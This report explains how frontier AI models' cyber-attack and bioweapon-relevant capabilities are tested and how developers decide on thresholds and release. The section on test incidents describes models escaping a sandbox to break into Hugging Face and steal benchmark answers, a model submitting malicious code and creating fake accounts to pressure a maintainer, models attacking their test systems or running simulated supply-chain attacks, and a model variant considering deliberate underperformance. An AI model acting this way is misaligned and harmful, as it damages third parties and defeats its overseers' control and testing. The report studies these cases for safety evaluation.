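AI agents are still weak at laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five of them on 20 decisions from real research projects. Each agent received a project's records up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next, then made the decision itself. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. With a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so a user who knew what to hint at might get much better advice than a novice would.

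Only a new trial could show how much the newer models help novices in practice, but a developer can't wait for one before every release. Four new frontier models came out while the last trial was running. METR recommends running large trials about every six months and using them to check what the faster benchmarks indicate. It considers experienced staff harder to find than money, and it wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

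Under this plan, a company might offer a model for several months before learning that it gives more help than expected. METR considers that tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the model's safeguards. METR would not apply this reasoning to releases the developer can't reverse, such as open-weight models.

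## Measuring how well a model finds and exploits vulnerabilities

Cyber tests give more direct results than biological ones because testers can run an exploit and see whether it works. But hacking involves several skills, and most tests measure only one, so the results are easy to misread.

### From finding a flaw to completing an attack

A model finds a flaw when it locates a mistake in a program without being told about it. Reproducing a known flaw is easier, because the model starts with a description of the flaw and only has to trigger it. Exploiting a flaw is a further step, in which the model uses it to gain something, such as control of the program. A whole attack combines exploits with other steps, such as moving from one computer to the next, to reach the attacker's goal.

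Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on several of these skills before its release in June 2026. Anthropic itself ran the tests in the table, with the safeguards off.

| Test | What the model received | What counted | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A description of a known flaw | Reproducing that flaw in one try | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | A flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch | Share of 16 stages of exploitation reached | 40% | 69% | 78% |
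| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an older model had found | A full working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz | A place to start in the code, with no clue about the flaw | Causing a crash or worse | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |

Opus 4.8 scored nearly as high as Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests how well a model reproduces flaws, but it wrote a working Firefox exploit only a tenth as often. The CyberGym scores alone would have made the two models look about equally dangerous.

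These scores have to be read alongside the help the model was given. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 started from crashes in 50 categories and attacked a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox, the layer that normally contains such an attack. Its 88.4% success rate therefore doesn't mean it could take over an ordinary user's computer 88.4% of the time. OSS-Fuzz gives the model less help, but Anthropic chose about 830 starting points where some inputs were already known to crash the software, so the 80% can't be applied to software in general. Mythos 5 gained full control on only 13 of those targets, or fewer than 2%. It was far better at exploiting flaws it had been given than at finding a flaw and then exploiting it fully.

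Exploit scores don't predict whole attacks well either. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview on all four tests in the table. But when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on a simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did.

### Comparing scores between models

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a specified real vulnerability. Researchers at UC Berkeley created it with OpenAI and other AI companies. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In November OpenAI gave a small group of approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

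Scores from different announcements are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. The Hacker News (2026) later reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher there, but OpenAI's November figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber is 32.1%. The test conditions had presumably changed, so GPT-6 Cyber's lead over GPT-5.6-Cyber is more informative than its lead over a score published months earlier.

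One condition that can change is the budget. On ExploitBench, Anthropic allowed 300 turns per attempt. When Mythos 5 stopped early, an automatic message told it to keep trying, which raised its average from 10.44 stages to 10.75. That is a small gain, but the number of attempts can matter much more. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

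1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, 20 attempts at Opus 4.8's Firefox rate of 8.8% would give an 84% chance of at least one working exploit. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing. Still, an attacker can often try again cheaply, so a score based on a single attempt understates what that attacker could achieve.

Testers also have to separate what a model can do from what it agrees to do. When OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced cybersecurity work, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Most of that difference presumably comes from refusals. Companies therefore measure ability with the safeguards off or reduced, which is the right choice for judging the danger of a stolen or jailbroken model.

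### When a benchmark reaches its maximum

In September, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, less than three months after Mythos 5 scored 78%. A perfect score doesn't show what a model can do beyond the test, and the test can't distinguish Astra from later models that also score 100%. Anthropic has stopped running an older benchmark, Cybench, for this reason.

OpenAI also worried about contamination. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws disclosed since 2024, and a model that read about some of them during training could score well by remembering published solutions, without being able to work them out. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze, which treats the gap between Astra's scores on the two versions as a measure of how much the newer flaws matter.

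The gap doesn't show how much Astra had memorised, because the 20 newer flaws were all of high severity and may have been harder. With so few flaws, two or three unusually difficult ones would noticeably lower the score. The new version will soon be outdated, since researchers will publish analyses of those flaws too and later models will train on them.

OpenAI had asked Astra to exploit known flaws in this test, but Astra also discovered and exploited two previously unknown ones, which the score could not reflect. OpenAI began disclosing both to the maintainers.

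Evaluators test models on real, current software partly because it can contain flaws that nobody has published. OpenAI had experts direct Astra to attack a browser and an operating system with strong protections. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits. Opening a single file in the browser gave the attacker control of the computer. OpenAI relied on both this work and the benchmarks when it rated Astra Critical.

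Expert-led testing comes closer to what the Critical threshold describes, but outsiders can't easily repeat it. Experts choose the targets and decide when to stop, and a skilled expert may get more out of a model than a novice would. Once a flaw has been fixed, testers can't repeat the same test with the next model on the updated software. Experts also can't say what share of a real program's flaws a model found, because nobody knows how many there are. With a benchmark built from known flaws, testers can count how many the model missed.

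### The Linux and Firefox counts

The largest published result on real software concerns the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline with separate stages for finding flaws, confirming them, assessing whether an attacker could exploit them, and drafting patches. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber, running in this pipeline, reproduced 1,724 flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 working exploits with the same research software.

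Each of the 948 exploits gave full control of the machine to someone who already had limited access to it. That is serious, especially on servers that many customers share, but an attacker would first need a separate way to get limited access. The system tested the exploits in isolated environments. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) puts their average cost at $1,279. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that they included at least ten previously unknown techniques.

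Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026) notes that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, so the system was not the first to find all of them. The word "patched" in the headline also overstates the result, because the system drafted patches that Linux's maintainers still had to review and adopt. The failure to exploit the other 776 flaws does not show that they are harmless, since it may reflect the limits of the model or its budget.

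Bot Mutiny points out that all the figures come from OpenAI's own tests. The count of exploits is probably the more reliable of the two, because an exploit either gives control of the machine or it doesn't, whereas people can disagree about whether a crash is a security flaw.

The Firefox findings have better outside confirmation. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity, and it supplied evidence and a repeatable test for each. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), mentions that earlier AI models had already examined Firefox. The number is more impressive because those searches had missed all 81 flaws.

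It also makes the number useless for ranking models. Mythos Preview's total of 271 includes flaws below high severity, and the model searched code that stronger models had not yet searched. To compare two models fairly, a tester would have to give both the same version of the code and the same budget, then have the same people judge the reports.

Severity ratings can be too high or too low. Claude overrated many of the vulnerabilities it found in open-source software, while GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more serious than previously reported. A working exploit helps settle disagreements about severity because it proves that at least one attacker could use the flaw.

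A benchmark score that counts only real flaws doesn't show how many false reports a model makes. Suppose two models each find 20 real flaws in a program, but one submits 25 reports and the other 200. Both get the same score, but maintainers would have to read 5 false reports from the first model and 180 from the second. False reports matter much less to an attacker, who can have a computer test 200 possible exploits overnight and discard those that fail. A company deciding whether a model is dangerous could therefore give false reports little weight, even though they might make the model almost useless to an overworked maintainer.

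Access to source code matters too. Linux and Firefox are open source, but an attacker often can't see a website's code. On a new test of finding flaws in web applications without their source code, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and Astra found 32.0%.

### Test networks and defended networks

AISI tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are practice computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. In June, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had completed it in six of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. No model had completed "Doing Life", a similar range with basic defences such as antivirus software on every computer, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

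A long attack can fail even when a model is good at every part of it. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each of 23 steps and could not retry, it would finish the whole attack only 9% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish 31% of the time, and at 99% it would finish 79% of the time. A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Models can often retry a step, which raises these figures, but the same pattern helps explain why results on ranges can change suddenly from one model to the next.

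Anthropic's cyber ratings depend on this difference between partial and complete attacks. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two tiers of cyber risk. A model in the upper tier can carry out operations completely on its own, including developing new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier, despite its high exploit scores.

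The ranges AISI used in June contained planted weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, that formed a route to the goal. AISI also gave the model a starting point inside the network, and nobody responded when the defences detected an attack. AISI concluded only that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly protected company networks that it already had access to.

AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", removes the planted attack route. Its designers modelled the likely threats and put the network through a security review. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both models solved the range with their cyber safeguards disabled. Critics can no longer say that models succeed only where a tester has planted a route. The range still doesn't test models against people who notice an intruder and cut off access, which would require live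 defenders in every run.

### When a test causes harm

To find out how dangerous a model is, testers turn off its safeguards and instruct it to attack a target in a test environment. If that environment has a flaw, the model may attack a real system.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in an environment with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in the surrounding software and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, then broke into its systems and took the answers from a live database. OpenAI noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's security team also detected it and stopped it. The models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

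The stolen answers would have made the benchmark score invalid. But the break-in was better evidence of the models' ability than the benchmark, because the models had carried out a whole attack on a real company with working defences. OpenAI similarly wrote that the abilities AISI had measured on its ranges apply in real settings.

AISI also had an incident that month. Its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without cyber safeguards. AISI says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. A warning in the instructions is therefore a poor substitute for a secure test environment.

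Both organisations changed how they test. OpenAI shut down the prototype and put stricter controls on its infrastructure, including tighter isolation and network restrictions, accepting that these would slow its research. It also built decoy tests from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

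AISI now tests for this behaviour entirely in simulation. Other AI models simulate the computers and people that the tested model encounters, so nothing it does reaches a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly the opposite of OpenAI's finding. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes fake identities and malicious code in simulated open-source projects, much like the behaviour in the July incident.

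The two results can both be right. OpenAI's decoys tested whether a model would break into the systems around its own test, and OpenAI had trained Astra with particular attention to such limits. AISI's scenarios gave models other ways to misbehave. Fixing the exact behaviour behind one incident may leave similar behaviour in place, so AISI's result is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's decoys alone.

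Simulation can show what a model attempts, but when another model invents the target's responses, evaluators can't tell whether an exploit would have worked. Tests of ability therefore still need real software running on real computers, which requires containment. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber, without special security instructions, stayed within its limits in 99.93% of test cases, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. At 99.93%, the model would still exceed its limits in about seven of every 10,000 runs.

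## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed on incomplete evidence

Biological tests rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold, but the developer still has to release the model or hold it back. The developer's choice depends on what it assumes when the evidence is inconclusive.

A developer can wait to take precautions until someone has shown that a model is dangerous, or take them whenever nobody can rule the danger out. Neither rule requires precautions for a model that can barely answer a biology question. Only the second requires them for a model that outscores virologists on an exam but has an unknown effect in a laboratory, and many leading models are now in that position.

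The rules also give companies different incentives to test. If a company acts only on proof of danger, it can avoid acting by running no tests. Under the precautionary rule, a company that skips the tests has to add the protections because it hasn't ruled out the danger. Testing was very uneven when Ho and Berg compared eight AI companies in June 2025. They counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and knew of no published information about any from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

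Nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker, so a company that followed the precautionary rule literally would never release anything. A company has to decide how small the remaining risk must be before it releases a model, and companies have not published a number for that.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was the first clear use of the precautionary rule. Anthropic gave the model its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, designed for models with roughly what it now calls CB-1 abilities, although it had not found that Opus 4 had those abilities. In a statement quoted by Ho and Berg, Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

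The precaution was fairly easy for Anthropic to take because it could still sell the model. It had to run classifiers and tighten its security, but it did not have to delay the release until someone determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. A company would find the same rule much harder to follow if it meant giving up the product.

Ho and Berg thought the evidence behind the decision was weak, because scores on public benchmarks were a poor guide to a real attempt and companies described their other tests too briefly for outsiders to judge. For example, in Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's cut-off for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%, which was possible only if the scale went above 100%. Anthropic had not published the scale.

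Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic's precautions largely justified, because the tests did not rule out that possibility. Someone who required proof of danger before supporting precautions could accept the same evidence and conclude that the protections were unnecessary.

The results of the laboratory trial with novices were inconclusive and came after Anthropic had to decide, so they don't show that Anthropic was wrong.

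### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5

Anthropic now treats its leading models as having crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, by default. It wrote that it would need "compelling evidence to the contrary" to treat Mythos 5 otherwise. This is close to the precautionary rule. For CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic comes close to requiring proof, because it treats a model as below the threshold until the evidence convinces it that the model can replace a rare specialist.

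In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model that Anthropic assessed under its rewritten policy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that part of the system card, notes that the new policy put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a companion summary, says one reason was that the model was poor at judging how complex an experiment needed to be. The expert ratings and the written-plan trial also supported the decision.

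The decision on Mythos 5 in June was much closer, and Anthropic described the model as "near the border" of CB-2. The strongest evidence that it had crossed the threshold came from a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the problem, and the other three were general microbiologists.

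Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic took these results as a sign that generalists with the model could replace world-leading specialists on at least some tasks, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

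There were only six teams, and if all of them had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is consistent with the model having erased the specialists' advantage, but it isn't strong evidence that generalists with the model do better. Since every team had the model, nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage on this task would have been without it.

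Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced an idea that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and would carry out a plan even after noticing a flaw in it. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also said it could not test whether any of the model's biological designs would work, so the danger is unproven but cannot be ruled out.

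The change to the definition of CB-2 two weeks earlier may have decided the outcome. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds much like the earlier definition, although to meet it Anthropic would also have had to expect harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic had called the change a clarification, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold".

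Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, so it gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restricted advanced biology research and planned to let vetted researchers use Mythos 5. Anthropic's policy requires little more than this at CB-2, so declaring the threshold crossed would probably have changed the release very little, but it would have given governments and other companies important information.

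### From Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams, two of which had specialists. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher because they noticed technical problems that the model had not mentioned. But the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

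Biologists gave Mythos 5.1's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, no higher than before, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. Anthropic found that the model was still weak in ideas and judgement, and it named two more weaknesses that it considered disqualifying. The model sometimes misreported what a scientific paper had found, and it stated guesses with unjustified confidence when planning laboratory work. A user would need expertise to catch either kind of mistake.

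In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, a model from its less expensive line. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November with a different exercise. Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Sixteen participants worked on each problem.

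| Model | Participants | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Six teams, three with specialists | Two generalist teams beat every specialist team; graders estimated an average of 72.5 working days without AI |
| Mythos 5.1 | Five teams, two with specialists | Specialist teams scored slightly higher; graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart |
| Mythos 5.2 | 16 people on each of two problems | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility; graders estimated 15 working days without the model |

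The tasks were different, so the fall from 72.5 days to 15 doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was less useful than Mythos 5. A better comparison is with Opus 5.5, for which the graders estimated 8.4 days. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 people on the virus problem and 14 of the 16 on the metals problem said they could not have finished in time without the model.

The participants' enthusiasm is compatible with the low feasibility scores. The model seems to have helped people produce three weeks' work in two days, but experts did not expect that work to succeed. For CB-2 the feasibility score matters more, since a team gains little from replacing its specialist with a model whose plans fail. But a score of 3 is hard to interpret without knowing what a leading specialist would get in the same 16 hours without AI. If the specialist would also get 3, the score is not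 evidence that the model falls short.

Anthropic's stated reasons concerned Mythos 5.2's judgement. The company found the model very good at reviewing scientific literature and analysing data, but described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited work that was only superficially relevant, treated minor variations on existing research as new, and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic had made much the same objection to Mythos 5 five months earlier, so the decision depends heavily on one kind of weakness persisting.

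### When testers underrate a model

An exercise shows only what its participants got out of one version of a model. If they elicit its capabilities poorly, they will underrate it, and someone with more time or better tools may do much more with the same model.

Tests can understate a model's abilities if they use a different version from the one being released. For red teaming, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" variant, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The Mythos 5 variant still considered refusing or deliberately doing badly on a small fraction of risky biology tasks, though Anthropic thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic was more concerned about the Mythos 5.1 variant, which it suspected had worse judgement than the model it was about to release, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. Some of the evidence for placing Mythos 5.1 below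 CB-2 may therefore have come from a weaker model.

Faulty tools can also lower a score. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic discovered errors in the software it had used to test Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. The corrected scores differed only slightly, but nobody knew about the errors when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.8. Participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise reported significant problems with the products and tools around the model. An attacker might have the same problems or fix them.

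A small budget has a similar effect. In one automated test, a model predicts how well biological sequences work and then designs better ones. Anthropic compares the results with those of 57 skilled people, who had up to three hours each. The model gets two hours of tool use and a million tokens (small pieces of text). Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 results estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, because its tokens cost about $50 and an expert's time costs $150 to $250 an hour.

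Anthropic also ran a version of this test with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because the earlier attempts may also have helped, it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the larger budget, but the standard test clearly understates what the model can do.

Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting good results from a model is reassuring, because attackers would face it too. This argument is reasonable for novices but much weaker for CB-2, because a well-funded expert team could hire someone skilled at using AI models, as Anthropic did for its own exercises.

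Some weaknesses also disappear quickly. Reviewers complained that Mythos 5 invented citations, and Anthropic expected better prompts and software to reduce the problem. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented them, but Anthropic reported that it still produced few new ideas, even with persistent effort. A decision based on that lasting weakness is safer than one based on mistakes that a user could fix with better instructions.

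Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic plans to retire one automated biology test because it doubts that designs that score well would work in reality. It also gives less weight to high scores in general because it has seen models do worse in ordinary research than on well-defined tasks.

### Outside criticism of the decisions

Critics outside Anthropic mostly agree with its verdicts. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 results thought the model probably fell short of CB-2, and Mowshowitz thought the same of Mythos 5.2. They object to how Anthropic reached its verdicts, and the same methods may not be good enough for a more capable model.

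When only a few experts rate a model, a single extra rating could change the overall impression. Three chemists rated Mythos 5.1. Two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0, meaning that it offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. Recruiting more experts would help, but it takes time, and companies have less time as releases come closer together.

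The critics also want someone independent to check assessments of biological risk. Anthropic hires outside organisations to run and grade some of its tests, but for Mythos 5.1 it disclosed no outside assessment of whether the evidence supported its conclusion. It has accepted more scrutiny in other areas. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary of its assessment, Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text.

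Three weeks before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model, including a version without biological safeguards. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings after four days and a final report four days before the release. That is very little time for biological testing, and the decision to release the model was OpenAI's. But SecureBio could publish its own findings, so the public did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

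Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic never said what would have changed its verdict is fair, although Anthropic does set some passing scores in advance for its automated tests. Every model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 has passed one of these tests, which concerns a harmless virus used in gene therapy. None of those passes led to a CB-2 verdict, because Anthropic considers passing the automated tests necessary but not sufficient. The verdict depends on the human exercises, for which Anthropic has published no passing score.

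A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 would be more reassuring if Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat a 6 as crossing the threshold. Without such a commitment, it could respond to a 6 by pointing to some other weakness. Mowshowitz also doubts that these methods would catch a dangerous model in time, because each model is only a little better than the last. A company that compares each new model mainly with its predecessor would be especially likely to miss a dangerous one.

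### OpenAI's biological ratings

OpenAI rates both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, High for biological and chemical abilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It rates both Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI also arrived at the High rating through the precautionary rule. It first applied the rating in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Later models have scored higher on biology tests, so OpenAI would find it hard to justify giving them a lower rating.

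OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for the High and Critical thresholds. SecureBio's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was not a distinct step up in biology from earlier models fits a rating below Critical, but it supports that rating only if OpenAI was right that the earlier models were below Critical too.

OpenAI is also trying to measure the abilities that Anthropic's experts found lacking. Turner describes two of its exploratory tests. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well a model estimates the likelihood that an experiment will support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent a method for a prediction task in computational biology, and OpenAI scores the method's accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research nobody has anticipated.

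Such tests could make judgements about originality less dependent on a few experts' impressions. But they are still small, and choosing which experiment to do takes more than predicting its result. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model, also lists a test on the same gene-therapy task that Anthropic uses. If the two companies used the same data and published comparable scores, outsiders could see whether they were applying the same threshold.

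### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how a company could reach a decision without certainty. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under test are dangerous. The test misses 30% of dangerous models, and it correctly clears 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Test clears the model | Test flags the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
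| Dangerous models | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Safe models | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

If the test clears the model, the chance that it is dangerous is 30 ÷ 840, or about 3.6%, which is almost two thirds lower than before the test. If the test flags the model, the chance is 70 ÷ 160, or about 44%.

The company also has to compare the harm from releasing a dangerous model with the harm from delaying a release. Suppose the first is 200 times as large as the second. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm from release is 200 × p times the harm from delay, so delay is the better choice whenever p is above 0.5%.

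At a 3.6% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected loss from releasing it is about 7 times the loss from delay, so the company should delay even though the test cleared the model. A company that waited for proof of danger would release it. If proof means "more likely than not", the company would also release a flagged model, which is still more likely to be safe than dangerous, at an expected loss almost 88 times the loss from delay.

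The example also shows that an informative test can be useless for the decision. With these numbers, the company should delay release whatever the result. A clear result would justify release only if the test missed no more than about 4% of dangerous models.

### Changing the assumptions

The conclusion depends on numbers that nobody knows. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others, except that the last two rows use three tests instead of one.

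| Assumption | Chance of danger after clear results | Delay justified above | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.6% | 0.5% | Delay |
| Only 1% of such models are dangerous | 0.3% | 0.5% | Release |
| The test misses only 3% of dangerous models | 0.4% | 0.5% | Release |
| Wrongful release costs 20 times as much as delay | 3.6% | 5% | Release |
| Three tests with unrelated errors | 0.4% | 0.5% | Release |
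| Three tests, where 15% of dangerous models pass all of them for a shared reason | 2.3% | 0.5% | Delay |

The starting figure of 10% matters a great deal and should change from one model to the next. A company that has just described a model as near the threshold should start with a higher figure for its successor. A run of clear results on earlier, weaker models is therefore poor evidence about a stronger one.

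The miss rate is probably the hardest number to defend. To measure it, testers would need a set of models they knew to be dangerous, and no such set exists in biology. Poor elicitation raises the miss rate without anyone noticing, because a dangerous model that performs badly in testing looks the same as a safe one.

Running more tests helps less if the tests share a fault. Three tests with unrelated errors would bring the risk below 0.5%, though they would also wrongly flag about 27% of safe models. But if all three used the same weakened variant of the model, a dangerous model could pass every one for the same reason. This is the best argument for having an outside group run different tests with its own methods instead of checking the company's calculations.

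The ratio of 200 between the harm from a wrongful release and the harm from a delay has to be an average over possible outcomes, because a dangerous model will not always lead to a disaster. For example, a catastrophe might be 20,000 times as harmful as a delay but follow only 1% of wrongful releases. Someone who thinks attackers are extremely rare will choose a lower ratio. After a clear result in the original example, delay remains the better choice as long as the ratio is above 28, so people can disagree widely about the harm and still agree to wait.

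The calculation also assumes that the company will use the delay to run a better test or build protections. If it waits a month and does neither, it has lost the month and faces the same decision again.

Finally, the company may have more choices than release and delay. Suppose safeguards would prevent 90% of the expected harm from a dangerous model. The ratio would fall from 200 to 20, and delay would be justified only if the probability that the model is dangerous were above 5%. The company could then release a cleared model with safeguards, since that probability would be 3.6%, but would still have to hold back a flagged one, for which it would be 44%. Anthropic handled Mythos 5 in roughly this way, although it published neither a probability nor a cost.

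## Choosing between withholding, limited access and general release

A developer can release a model to everyone, wait, release only some of its abilities, or give the whole model to a few people. Anthropic and OpenAI each did the last two in 2026, after deciding that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra were too good at attacking software for a general release.

### From a pause to full release

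The table starts with the most restrictive choice.

| Choice | Evidence that would justify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause development | Training or testing the model could itself cause serious harm | Lost research time, while competitors may continue |
| Keep the model internal | Staff can work with it safely, but nobody yet knows what outsiders could do with it | The public can neither use the model nor examine it |
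| Give it to selected defenders | They can use it to reduce the danger before attackers have anything similar | Unequal protection, and more places from which access can leak |
| Offer it generally with some abilities blocked | Skilled people have tried hard to get past the blocks and failed | The blocks also stop some honest users |
| Release it fully | Even without safeguards, the model adds little to what attackers already have | If the estimate is wrong, attackers get the ability too |

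A pause makes sense when models can cause harm without customers using them, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. But it only helps if the company uses the time to fix whatever made the work unsafe.

When a developer keeps a model internal, it gives up less than everyone else does, because its own staff can still use the model for research. The developer can easily defend this arrangement for a few weeks of testing, but would struggle to defend it for years.

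Early access for defenders gives more people a dangerous tool, so it is worth the risk only if defenders have something useful to do with the model. General release is safer through a service than as published weights, because the developer can add restrictions later.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic suspected early in training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before widespread internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic then found that the model could independently discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

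Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, not its ability to find them. Users also didn't need much skill. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning.

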